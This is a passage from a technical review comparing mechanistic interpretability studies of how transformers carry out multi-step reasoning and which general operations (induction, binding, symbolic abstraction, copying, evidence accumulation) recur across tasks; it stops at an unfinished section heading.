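Li and Subramani mostly treat the lack of specificity as a failure of circuit discovery, but they also suggest that training may favour general-purpose operations that serve many behaviours. Such reuse could help a model generalise. They suggest that a model can follow a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt probably because it applies the same retrieval and binding steps to material it has never seen. If so, a circuit reported to have no shared parts would be the suspicious one, and the shared core would deserve study in its own right.

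Head 15.18 in Llama fits the idea of a shared mechanism, since it finds the digits in one task and the names in another. But attention patterns can mislead, as Wen and colleagues showed, and this head might pass on different information in each task. The evidence would be much stronger if internal states from one task did the same job in the other, which Li and Subramani did not test. They also followed a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B, through training, and found that the parts recurring across examples of a task were most stable early on. That is not what one would expect if training steadily built up a set of reusable parts, although the model was close to guessing on most of the tasks for most of that time.

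## What separate studies of multi-step reasoning agree and disagree on

A multi-step task has at least one intermediate result. If A leads to B and B leads to C, a model going from A to C must either work out B or find a way to reach C without it. Several groups have traced how transformers do this in logic puzzles, remembered facts and arithmetic. Nearly every group used a different model and method, and different names for the steps it found. Most of the studies deal with implicit reasoning, which a model does within a single prediction without writing out its steps. Many current systems write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so these findings cover only part of how such systems reason.

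### Looking up rules in the prompt

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer network with one attention head per layer and about 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. Each prompt lists the 15 links of a 16-node tree as parent–child pairs, then gives the goal, which is a node at the end of a branch, and then the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal. For example, if the root is 4, the goal is 9 and the links include 4→8, 4→13, 8→2, 8→11, 2→5 and 5→9, the model should continue with 8, 2, 5, 9. It gets the whole path right on 99.7% of trees it has never seen.

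Node 4 has two children, and its own links don't show which one leads to 9, so the model works backwards from the goal. The layer-1 head copies every parent into its child's position, so the position of "9" in "5→9" also holds a 5. It also copies the goal into the last position of the prompt. In each later layer, the head at the last position finds the link whose child matches the node it has just reached and retrieves the parent. Brinkmann and colleagues call these later heads deduction heads. In the example, layer 2 retrieves 5, layer 3 retrieves 2, layer 4 retrieves 8 and layer 5 retrieves 4. The path starts at 4, so the next step is 8.

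They tested this with causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from another input that should carry the same information if the hypothesis is right. For example, the layer-3 head should pass on only the node two links above the goal, so its output on a different tree with the same node in that position should work just as well. For paths of up to five links, these swaps preserved close to 100% of the model's performance.

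The model can climb only five links in five layers. For longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes at the same time and stores the partial paths at positions it doesn't need for anything else, such as commas, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. The last position then joins partial paths that overlap. Replacing the contents of the register tokens with those from another tree had no effect for paths of up to four links, almost none for paths of five, and a clear effect for longer paths.

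The last two heads also supply a fallback guess. Every link except those leaving the current node lowers its child's score and raises its parent's. A dead end is never a parent, so most dead ends have their scores lowered. A child of the current node that has children of its own has its score raised but not lowered, so it ends up with a higher score. The analysis is incomplete because the model was trained on links in random order, but Brinkmann and colleagues examined only prompts that list them from the bottom of the tree upwards.

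*A Implies B* (2024) examines a similar kind of lookup in the pretrained models Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-7B. Each prompt contains two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", truth values for A, B and D, and a question about the truth value of C. After a few solved examples, the models write a short proof. If A is true and B is false, the proof should begin with "A", and the study traces how the model picks that letter. In the comparison prompt, the question is about E, so the proof should begin with "D". Accuracy ranged from 70% to 86%, although the two smaller models only had to handle "or", not "and".

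In Gemma-2-9B, four families of heads act one after another:

- Queried-rule locating heads act at the letter in the question. The clearest example puts over 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the right rule.
- Queried-rule mover heads carry this information to the last token.
- Fact-processing heads then attend to the relevant fact.
- Decision heads attend to the letter that starts the proof.

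The model kept 94% of its logit difference when only 13 heads from these families ran normally and all others were fixed to their values from the comparison prompt. It kept 17% without the fact-processing heads, and when any one of the other families was left out, it gave the wrong letter a higher logit than the right one.

A rule-locating head and a deduction head seem to do the same job. The deduction head starts from 9 and finds the link that ends in 9, and the rule-locating head starts from C and finds the rule that ends in C. The tree model repeats this lookup in layer after layer, while Gemma does it once and passes the result to heads that look for a fact.

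Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, asked what changes when a model can write its steps down. They call this horizontal reasoning because it runs along the text, and call implicit reasoning vertical because it runs up through the layers. Their horizontal task gives five implications, such as K→F, C→D, B→C, A→B and D→E, and asks whether A→E follows. The model writes the chain A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E and then a 1 for "yes". A network with two attention layers and no MLP blocks learned to do this, mostly with induction-like heads, which look up A and return B, the opposite direction from a deduction head. The intermediate results are in the text, so the model can read them at the next step.

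For vertical reasoning, Maltoni and Ferrara trained a six-layer model on the tree task. Here too, training on written steps helped, but they think the steps worked as a curriculum. That makes sense, because the last steps of a path are close to the goal and need little climbing, so the model can learn them before the long climbs. Models trained without written steps learned neither task, except where biases in the data offered a shortcut. The evidence for the study's circuits is weaker than in the other studies, because Maltoni and Ferrara read attention patterns and decoded activations without intervening on them.

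### Ruling out the repeated term

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied syllogisms in GPT-2 Medium. They used the prompt "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with random letters, and measured the logit of C minus the logit of B. Logically, this is a two-step chain that a deduction head could follow, but GPT-2 Medium uses a different mechanism and is 67% accurate.

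Early heads push the model towards B, because "A are" was followed by "B" earlier in the prompt. Induction heads at the second B mark it as a repeat. Head 11.10, acting at the position of C, reads this information and writes a signal there that lowers the score of B. Later heads, including 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12, carry the contents of C's position to the end of the prompt, while head 19.1 lowers the scores of the repeated letters. The intermediate result is therefore a signal against B, stored at the position of C.

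Kim and colleagues located these heads by replacing the second B with an unused letter, which breaks the chain, and by changing all the letters at once. They then replaced heads' outputs with their averages, and found that removing the circuit lowered performance and keeping only the circuit restored it. The result held when they replaced letters with numbers, or "All … are" with "Each … is".

With real words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was not sufficient for false premises such as "All people are blond". Changing the subject of the syllogism should not affect the answer. Doing so had almost no effect with letters, but with words it lowered the logit difference by 0.66 on average. Kim and colleagues think that heads carrying world knowledge interfere with the circuit.

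The prompt also has a simpler solution. A and B each occur twice and C occurs once, so a model can answer by naming the term that isn't repeated. The same trick solves the indirect object task. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on all 15 unconditionally valid forms of syllogism, and it was necessary and sufficient for the four on which the model scored at least 60%. But results on these forms can't show whether the model is using logic or picking the unrepeated term, because that term is the right answer in every one of them.

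This study and one by Merullo and colleagues, on the same model, use different names for what appears to be the same step. Head 15.14 is a Mover Head in their indirect-object circuit and a "positive copy head" in the syllogism circuit. Head 19.1, which suppresses the repeated word in both tasks, is their Negative Mover Head and a "positive suppression head" for syllogisms. "Negative" refers to the head's effect on the word it reads, while "positive" refers to its effect on the right answer. As described, head 19.1 has the same function in both tasks, although someone comparing only the labels would probably think it had two.

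The rest of the two circuits matches less well. The Inhibition Heads in the name task steer the attention of later heads, whereas head 11.10 directly suppresses B at the position of C. Nobody has tested whether an internal state from a name prompt still works when moved into a syllogism. In other model families, Kim and colleagues found a similar flow of information in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. In two small Qwen models, the suppression happens at the last token instead.

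### Chaining two remembered facts

Unlike the tasks above, where the rules are in the prompt, two-hop recall requires the model to supply them from memory. An example is completing "The author of *Ulysses* was born in the city of". The first hop goes from *Ulysses* to James Joyce, and the second from Joyce to Dublin. The prompt never names Joyce, who is called the bridge entity. A model can recall Joyce and then his birthplace, or it can take a shortcut and connect *Ulysses* directly with Dublin, which would be easy to learn because the novel is set there.

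Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, studied the problem with abstract symbols. They trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on single facts, (a, r₁) → b and (b, r₂) → c. The networks failed on the combination (a, r₁, r₂), which was not in the training data. To find out why, the researchers took the internal state after (a, r₁), which should stand for b, and inserted it in place of b in the prompt (b, r₂). The model never produced c. It had learned b as an answer and b as an input without connecting the two.

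Lin, Chen and Xu fixed this by adding training examples that map b to itself, which they call the identity bridge. The networks could then answer the two-hop questions. It would be natural to conclude that they had started to chain the facts, but the analysis suggests otherwise. It uses a simplified model that weights all input tokens equally, so that each token gives a fixed score to every possible answer and the model adds the scores up. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic is the model's:

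| Input | b₁ | b₂ | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r₁ | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| r₂ | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| a₁ + r₁ | **4** | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| a₁ + r₁ + r₂ | 0 | −2 | **3** | 2 |

The relations decide whether the answer is a b or a c, and the subject decides which b or c it is. The model correctly outputs c₁ without using b₁. It outputs c₁ even if r₁ is missing, since a₁ + r₂ gives 5 for c₁ and 4 for c₂.

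The crucial entry is the 1 in row a₁, column c₁, because no training example pairs a₁ with c₁. The identity examples require the row for b₁ to have a high score for b₁, and the second hop requires it to have a high score for c₁. Gradient descent tends towards low-rank solutions, in which rows share patterns. The row for a₁ must also have a high score for b₁, so it picks up some of the score for c₁ as well. Without the identity examples, that entry would be 0 and the model would not favor c₁ over c₂. For the simplest version of the dataset, Lin, Chen and Xu proved that the model gets the right answer with the identity bridge but not without it, if the dataset is large enough.

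They found a similar sign in pretrained models they had fine-tuned on single facts. They used truncated prompts such as "the novel was born in the city of", which leave out the author. Fine-tuning clearly raised the probability of the right city for questions the model had learned to answer, but raised it only slightly for those it still got wrong. This is weaker evidence than the symbolic case, because a model might still fill in the missing author and chain the facts.

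Adding up scores works less well when one subject has several first relations, each leading to a different answer, because the subject's row then raises the scores of all those answers. Accuracy fell as the number of relations rose from one to nine, both in the simplified model and in GPT-2-style, Llama-style, Qwen-style and Gemma-style networks. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, or smaller initial weights restored much of the lost accuracy. In networks trained this way, the state after (a, r₁) moved close to the state for b, as it would if the model were passing through the bridge. So the same architecture can learn a shortcut or something closer to a chain, depending on its training.

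### Arithmetic with and without intermediate results

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network from scratch on chained sums such as "a=1+4,d=5-a,c=1+d", followed by a question about c, which is 1 here. The arithmetic is modulo 23 so that every number is a single token. The training problems had one to five steps, written in the order a person would solve them. The model scored 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step ones.

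Activation patching showed a diagonal pattern. When the researchers changed the first number, the effect appeared at the end of the first step in early layers, at the end of the second step in deeper layers, and so on. To check that these positions held the intermediate values, they changed "a=4+6,d=a+5" to "a=4+1,d=a+10", which alters a but leaves d at 15. The effect then faded after the second step, but it persisted when d also changed. Restricting attention to the six tokens of the current step destroyed the model's accuracy, and extending attention into the previous step quickly restored it.

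Networks trained on the steps in random order did much worse, and their accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. They had learned to collect the numbers and combine them directly. That works for "a=1+4,d=a+5", because 1, 4 and 5 can be added in any order. It fails for "d=5-a", because subtracting a means subtracting both 1 and 4. Lin, Xie and colleagues found the same weakness in the leading language models of the time.

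The paper's title suggests that implicit reasoning is always a shortcut, but the network trained on ordered steps did reason step by step. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning, that the shortcut works for fixed templates and collapses when the order is random. The paper's experiments instead link the fixed order with step-by-step reasoning and the random order with the shortcut.

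In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much of Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model, they could disable on sums such as 42 + 20 − 15. For roughly the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over other sums that have the same token in the same place. The state for 20 therefore still held the number and its position, but no information about the 42. For the next two layers, the last token could read the others. In the remaining layers, it could read only itself and the marker that begins the text.

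This stripped-down model got 99.5% of the A + B + C sums that the full model had got right. The figure was 94.4% for A + B − C, 71% for A × B and only 31.2% for A − B + C, though the full model itself was right on only 30% of the A − B + C sums. So for most of the three-number sums, Llama doesn't need to work out A + B at the position of B and pass the result on. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that all the computation specific to a sum can happen at the last token, after a brief transfer of information.

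### The accounts side by side

| Study and task | Model | Steps | Where intermediate results sit | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues, paths in trees | 6 layers, trained on the task | Store links, climb from the goal, join partial paths | Last position and register tokens | Swaps between trees that should be equivalent |
| *A Implies B*, propositional logic | Gemma-2 and Mistral, pretrained | Find the rule, move it, find the fact, decide | The letter in the question, then the last position | Patching after a change of question, with 13 heads kept |
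| Maltoni and Ferrara, written deduction | 2 attention layers, trained on the task | Complete a rule, start the next, give a verdict | The written text | None |
| Kim and colleagues, syllogisms | GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | Register the repeat, suppress it, copy what is left | Position of C | Patching, and replacing heads with averages |
| Lin, Chen and Xu, two-hop facts | GPT-2-style, trained on single facts | Relations pick the type of answer, the subject picks the answer | None needed for the shortcut | Putting the first hop's result in place of b |
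| Lin, Xie and colleagues, chained sums in order | 12 layers, trained on the task | Solve a step, pass the result to the next | End of each step | Patching and limits on attention |
| Mamidanna and colleagues, mental arithmetic | Llama-3-8B, pretrained | Wait, transfer, compute | Last position, if anywhere | Averaging early states and cutting attention |

Most rows loosely follow the same sequence, in which the model finds the relevant rule or fact, moves it to where it is needed, combines it with something else, and writes out the answer. Propositional logic fits this best, with a family of heads for nearly every step. But two of the four steps, moving information and writing out the answer, come from the architecture. A transformer predicts from the last position, so any correct account of a task whose answer depends on earlier words will include them, even an account of copying a name.

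The accounts differ in how the model finds and combines the relevant information. The tree model selects a link, while GPT-2 Medium rules out a letter. The network that learned sums in random order uses every number, so it doesn't need to select any. The two-hop shortcut combines a subject with two relations without forming the intermediate result.

Four of the studies pose some version of the inference from "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" to "A leads to C", and they find at least four procedures for it. The tree model works back from C to A, the horizontal model writes the chain forwards from A, GPT-2 Medium suppresses B, and the simplified two-hop model goes straight from A to C. When the rules are in the prompt, the studies agree that models find them by matching a token with an earlier copy of itself. The recall and arithmetic studies describe no similar mechanism.

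### Whether the steps follow the layers

Studies disagree most sharply about whether models compute intermediate answers in earlier layers and use them in later ones. According to the survey by Pan and colleagues, Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that early layers identify the bridge entity in two-hop questions and later layers use it to find the answer. Many errors arose because the bridge entity appeared too late. Copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one often corrected these errors, since it gave the model more layers to finish. Mamidanna and colleagues say their results on arithmetic contradict this account.

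Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this contradiction. A model can't look up the author's birthplace until it has identified the author, but 42 + 20 − 15 has no such dependency. The sign of each number is next to it in the prompt, so the model can combine all three at once. The chained sums of Lin, Xie and colleagues are different because a step like "d=5-a" reverses the sign of every term in a. A fair test of whether models do arithmetic layer by layer would need problems like these, or sums with brackets.

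The remaining disagreement is partly about vocabulary. "Layer by layer" can mean that the model computes one result at an early position and passes it to a later one, or that it computes several results at one position in successive layers. Mamidanna and colleagues cut the routes between positions, so their experiment addresses the first meaning. After the transfer, the model still had about 15 layers at the last token in which it could have added 42 and 20 and then subtracted 15. The experiment also shows only that the model can do without the earlier positions. An intact Llama may still compute A + B at the position of B and have a backup, as GPT-2 small does for its Name Mover Heads.

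The results in *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) are harder to dismiss because the paper studies the same kind of multi-hop questions as Biran and colleagues. It decodes entities from the model's internal states and records the earliest layer at which each can be read. Bridge entities were readable, so the model did represent intermediate facts. But the final answer often became readable at the last token in the same layer as the bridge entity did at the subject, or in an earlier layer. In Llama 3, this was true of four-hop questions in every setting, and the inversion became more common as the number of hops increased.

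If the model looked up one fact after another, four hops should need more layers than one, so the trend with the number of hops is evidence against a simple chain. However, the decoder may fail to read an entity that is present, and the model may use the entity at a different layer from the one where it becomes readable. Biran and colleagues intervened on the states, which is better evidence that the bridge entity matters for the questions they repaired.

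Shortcuts could reconcile the two findings. Pan and colleagues report work by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which performance dropped by nearly a factor of three after the researchers removed questions that a direct association could answer. If a dataset mixes such questions with ones that a shortcut can't answer, an average over it can show an early answer even though the model passes through the bridge on some questions. Rai and colleagues demonstrated the same mixture problem for circuits. Sorting the questions before averaging would be one way to test this explanation.

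### Trained on the task or pretrained

Findings also conflict on when a model starts working on the problem. *A Implies B* describes Gemma and Mistral as lazy because their circuit becomes active mainly after the question appears. Three-layer transformers trained on the same task are not lazy, and a linear probe can read a partial answer from their second layer. The study suggests that training explains the difference, which is plausible because a network trained on only one type of problem can prepare for the question, while a pretrained model can't predict what will follow a list of rules.

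But the method may exaggerate the difference. The main experiment compares two prompts that are identical up to the question. A transformer processes text from left to right, so its states before the question are also identical, and patching them can't reveal any preparation at those positions. The study also swapped the order of the rules and the values of the facts, which would reveal some of this preparation, and the strongest effects came from the rule-locating and fact-processing heads. To compare the models fairly, researchers would have to run the same probe on Gemma and the small networks.

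The studies also differ on the role of the MLP blocks. In *A Implies B*, the blocks after the first layer have little effect, while Lin, Xie and colleagues find that MLP blocks matter in the early and final layers. The difference in tasks probably explains most of this. Picking a letter from the prompt relies mainly on attention, whereas arithmetic has to produce a number that may not appear in the prompt. Experiments that change only the question also don't detect any work that the blocks do in the same way for both questions.

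Comparing trained and pretrained models across papers is difficult because the tasks differ too. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that studies of pretrained models typically use problems with about two inference steps, on which the models often reach only 70–80% accuracy. Studies of small models trained from scratch use chains of up to 15 steps and get near-perfect accuracy. Small models can be analyzed in much more detail, but they show what a transformer can learn rather than what a large language model does. Maltoni and Ferrara also think researchers often can't rule out statistical shortcuts in pretrained models. The syllogism results support this concern.

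The evidence that training matters is more convincing when the task stays the same. One example is the effect of weight decay on two-hop facts. Pan and colleagues describe another, a 2025 study in which Guo and colleagues gave pretrained models two-hop problems in the prompt along with irrelevant rules. The models guessed among plausible answers. After fine-tuning, they retrieved the intermediate entity and then used it to find the answer.

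Model size may also matter, even within a family. In Gemma-2-9B, the fact-processing heads mostly work through the decision heads, but in Gemma-2-27B many of them affect the output directly. The larger model also has heads that respond to "and" and "or". However, it was tested on a version of the task with both words, while the 9B model was tested only on "or", so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from size.

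## General operations that may serve many reasoning tasks

Studies of multi-step reasoning use different names for similar steps, such as finding a matching token or copying an answer. If models perform some of these steps the same way in many tasks, researchers could describe a few operations once instead of again for every task. The description of a general operation should cover its input, what it does and its output, without referring to any one task. Interventions give the best evidence that an operation is general. Removing it should harm every task that relies on it, and its output should still work when researchers move it from one task to another.

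### Repeating what came next

Induction heads are the best-known candidate. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. At the second "Aunt", the head attends to the word that followed the first one and copies "Sally" to the current position, which raises the score of "Sally" as the next word. The head can find "Sally" because a head in an earlier layer has recorded there that the previous word was "Aunt".

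Researchers have found induction heads, or closely related heads, in the circuits for tasks involving indirect objects, coloured objects, syllogisms and written chains of implications. These heads match tokens in the same way in each circuit, but later heads use the result differently.

Sawant and Krejčí write that researchers widely consider induction heads a building block of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. But copying from earlier text helps only if the answer is already there. The German word for "cat" does not appear in the prompt "hello → hallo; please → bitte; dog → Hund; cat →". *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Yin and Steinhardt found that a different set of heads is mainly responsible for learning from a few examples. Those heads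 produce function vectors, internal states that encode a task and can trigger it.

### Linking a name to an attribute

Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2024 that language models use binding IDs for entity binding, such as linking a box to its contents. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, explain the idea with the sequence "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", which the model should continue with "tall". The model adds one vector, the binding ID, to its states for "Alice" and "friendly", and a different one to its states for "Bob" and "tall". When "Bob" comes up again, the model looks up Bob's binding ID and retrieves the attribute with the same ID.

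The identifiers don't depend on the words they label, so the same operation could connect people with traits or boxes with objects. The proposal predicts that if researchers exchange the two identifiers, the model should answer "friendly". Li and Webb trained small networks on similar sequences of arbitrary tokens and measured how often intervening on the identifiers flipped the answer. The intervention always flipped it if any token could be a name or an attribute during training. The rate fell to 44% when every token had a fixed role, and to 23% when the vocabulary contained only five tokens.

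These sequences contain only two pairs, and Rai and colleagues' results with eight boxes suggest that longer lists may need more than one mechanism.

### Abstract rules in three stages

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a puzzle that a standard induction head can't solve. Each prompt has two complete examples and an unfinished third, all following the same pattern, either ABA or ABB. After "cat dog cat" and "pen hat pen", the model should continue "sun map" with "sun". The words are random and each example uses new ones, so an induction head has no earlier "map" to look up. Llama-3-70B solved 95% of these puzzles.

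Yang, Campbell and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads solve the puzzle:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the third word of each example with the first two. They output a label that amounts to "same as the first" or "same as the second".
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They read the labels from the finished examples and output the label that should come next.
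- Retrieval heads, in later layers, take this label and copy the word it refers to from the unfinished example.

To separate labels from words, the researchers patched activations between prompts in which the same word had different roles. Suppose one prompt contains "cat dog cat" and ends with "sun map", and another contains "dog cat cat" and ends with "map sun". The third word is "cat" in both, and the right answer to both is "sun". If the activation at the third word encodes only the word itself, moving it from the second prompt to the first should change nothing. If it encodes the label "same as the second", the model should complete "sun map" with "map", which is wrong for both prompts.

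The patches shifted the output in this direction. The effect appeared in early layers at the last word of each example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the account predicts. For the retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same rule and swapped the last two words. The effect then appeared in later layers.

Removing heads from any one of the three groups, starting with the most important, quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead removed the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all heads in the model to have the same effect. The patching and removal experiments used only 20 prompts each. The labels are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still contain traces of the particular words.

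This is good evidence that the procedure works for any words, but weaker evidence that it works for many tasks. The first version of the paper tests only ABA and ABB, which are two settings of one puzzle, and the label only has to distinguish two positions.

Comparing these heads with known ones doesn't settle the question either. The researchers scored every head on standard induction, using a prompt that repeats a sequence of 50 random tokens. This score hardly correlated with the head's symbolic induction score (r = 0.13), while a score for producing function vectors correlated with it at 0.82. The heads that predict the next label therefore seem to be the ones that encode tasks. But the symbolic induction and function vector scores both came from ABA and ABB prompts, so their correlation doesn't show what these heads do in other tasks, such as translation.

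### The same label with different machinery

Li and Webb also trained networks the size of GPT-2 small on a one-example version of this puzzle. Three heads in layer 1 behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but the networks had no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the last position of the prompt held the two words of the unfinished example in separate subspaces, and later layers rotated them depending on the rule, as if the output depended on only one of two slots and the rotation put the right word there.

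They then tested whether the label was general. They averaged the state at the third word separately over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts. In a new prompt, they subtracted one average and added the other. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the answer that the opposite rule requires.

| What the training data contained | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different prompts | near 0% |
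| 100,000 or more different prompts | 100% |
| 50 different tokens | 0% |
| 100 different tokens, two rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, ten rules | 95% |
| 500 or more different tokens | close to 100% |

The networks trained on 200 prompts failed on new ones, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The network trained with 100 tokens and two rules is more interesting because it solved new puzzles with a flip rate of only 5%. It had found a solution based on simple token statistics. With much longer training, its flip rate rose sharply, a change that testing accuracy alone would not have revealed.

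A network with no attention also reached a flip rate of 100%. It has no heads, so a search for symbol abstraction heads would have found nothing. Li and Webb don't know how this network computes the label. Their results suggest that researchers should define a general operation by what it represents and how that affects the answer, and ask separately which components carry it out.

### Heads that name the task

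Yang, Li and colleagues compared two ways of prompting a model to do the same task, by instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") and by example ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). They converted the outputs of attention heads into vocabulary scores and found that some heads produce words that describe the task. They call these lexical task heads. A head qualified if, in at least 10% of the prompts in one style, its ten highest-scoring words included at least one from a list of words for the task.

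In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instruction and example prompts for the same task shared 73% of these heads on average, across 17 simple tasks. The figure depends on the list of words and on rather loose thresholds, although the researchers report that lists written by other language models gave similar heads. Function vectors seem less general in this respect. Yang, Li and colleagues report that Davidson and colleagues found in 2025 that instructions and examples produce function vectors in mostly different heads.

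The researchers also checked that the shared heads pass on the same information across prompt styles. They averaged the heads' outputs over prompts in one style, scaled them up, and inserted them into the bare prompt "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. Accuracy on capitals rose by a similar amount for each style. Outputs from prompts about Japan's currency, a related task that may use some of the same heads, did not have this effect.

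The inserted outputs recovered 10–90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so in some tasks other components must carry most of the information. On questions that combine two tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is, activating the heads for both tasks recovered 12–50%.

The word that a head writes seems to steer later heads that retrieve facts. Strengthening the lexical task heads made more of these retrieval heads produce the right answer and repaired some prompts that the model had got wrong. Misleading examples had the opposite effect. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". North Korea is both the producer and the country of the Hwasong-6 missile. Such prompts activated the country-naming heads more strongly and the producer-naming heads less.

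### The same head or the same job

Some lexical task heads also appear in more than one task, but they write different words there. These are two examples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Head | Task and style | Words among its top outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 16.25 | Capital of a country, instruction | cities, towns |
| 16.25 | Capital of a country, examples | cities, towns |
| 16.25 | Producer of a product, instruction | companies, firms |
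| 13.22 | Opposite of a word, instruction | opposite, reverse |
| 13.22 | Plural of a word, examples | multiple |

An overlap score would count head 16.25 as shared between the two styles and between the two tasks, but only the comparison between styles shows that the head does the same thing in both cases. The currency experiment shows that overlap can also mislead for whole sets of heads, since two related tasks can share heads even when the outputs from one task can't be used in the other.

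A head can have one job and still write different outputs in different tasks. An induction head writes "Sally" in one text and something else in the next, but a single rule connects its input to its output. Head 16.25 may also follow a rule, such as "write the kind of thing the answer is". "Opposite" and "multiple" don't fit that rule, so head 13.22 would need another one, perhaps "write how the answer relates to the given word". To test such a rule, researchers would have to predict what the head writes in tasks they haven't examined. The rule can't cover every task, because unrelated tasks such as translation often use different heads.

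### Copying when the symbols have no fixed meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, come closer to establishing such a rule for one head. They trained small transformers on groups, which are sets whose elements combine in pairs to give another element of the same set. The hours on a clock are an example, since five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Each prompt lists facts such as "kc=f" and ends with an unfinished one. The letters get new meanings in every prompt, so the model can't memorise what "k" stands for. The main model, with four layers, solved these problems almost perfectly when the prompt was long enough. It also solved problems from eight-element groups it had not seen in training.

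The researchers wrote five possible procedures as ordinary computer programs and counted how many problems each could solve. They ran the programs in the order below, giving each one only the problems that the earlier ones had left unsolved. The first two columns are averages over prompts of different lengths. The last column is the model's accuracy on 50-fact prompts that the researchers built to test the procedure in that row.

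| Procedure | Share of random prompts | Share of prompts with nothing to copy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact from earlier | 67.9% | – | 100.0% |
| Copy the fact with the two letters reversed | 12.1% | – | 98.0% |
| Recognise the element that leaves others unchanged, like zero in addition | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99.0% |
| Rule out letters that can't be the answer | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97.0% |
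| Chain several facts together | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60.2% |

Ruling out letters works much like sudoku. In a group, two different facts that start with "k" can't have the same result, so "kb=g" means that "kc" is not g. If the model also knows which letters belong to the same group, only one possible answer may remain. Of the procedures, chaining is most like multi-step reasoning, and the model is weakest at it. The table shows only what each procedure could solve, so Todd and colleagues also intervened on the model.

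Head 3.6 does most of the copying. Moving its output from a prompt with a fact to copy into a prompt without one raised the probability of the right letter by 0.91, while moving any other head's output raised it by at most 0.08. For reversed facts the increase was 0.48, and again no other head had a strong effect. If the prompt contains both "kc=f" and "ck=f", the head attends to the exact match.

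The head's mistakes are the best evidence that it follows a copying rule. When the researchers added the false fact "kc=j" to a prompt with "kc=f", the head raised the scores of both f and j. In some groups the order of the elements matters, so copying a reversed fact can give the wrong answer. The head still copies in these groups, and more than 97% of the time it promoted the letter it attended to. It also lowers the score of the identity element (the one that leaves others unchanged) when that element appears in the question, so copying is not its only function.

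### Adding up evidence

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) describe networks that perform a different operation, inferring a cause from its effects. They trained 45 networks with only 4,051 parameters each on sequences of three symbols in random order. One symbol shows whether a cause is + or −. The other two are effects, each of which matches the cause with probability p. The sequences come from three contexts with separate sets of symbols, in which p is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

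If the two effects come first, the network should combine them to predict the cause. In log-odds, which turn the combining of evidence into addition, one effect contributes

λ = log(p / (1 − p))

Two effects that agree give 2λ, and two that disagree cancel. With p = 0.8, one + effect makes a + cause 80% likely, and two make it about 94% likely.

For each network, the researchers chose one context in which the network was never trained to predict the cause after seeing both effects, so it had to transfer this step from the other two contexts. It performed far better than a random baseline, but its error on this step was about ten times its average error over all positions.

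An attention head averages the two symbols, and the result points one way for +, the opposite way for −, and neither way if the effects disagree. Averaging two agreeing effects gives the same result as one alone, so this direction doesn't show how much evidence there is. The final layer normalisation adds that information. The internal state is smaller after two effects than after one, so dividing by its size makes the evidence larger. A circuit description that included only heads and MLP blocks would leave out this step. In the withheld context, the state shrinks only 67% as much as in the others, so the network gives two agreeing effects too little weight.

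Mohammadpour and Franke tested the direction by pushing the state along it after one effect. The predictions for the cause and the second effect should then change together. For example, if p = 0.8 and the cause becomes 80% likely to be +, the second effect should be + with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The predictions followed this relation closely, especially where the link between cause and effect was strongest.

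The networks therefore share an operation between contexts that have no symbols in common, though the contexts are otherwise the same task with a different value of p. The researchers also caution that the findings don't transfer directly to large models.

### Moving and reusing addition

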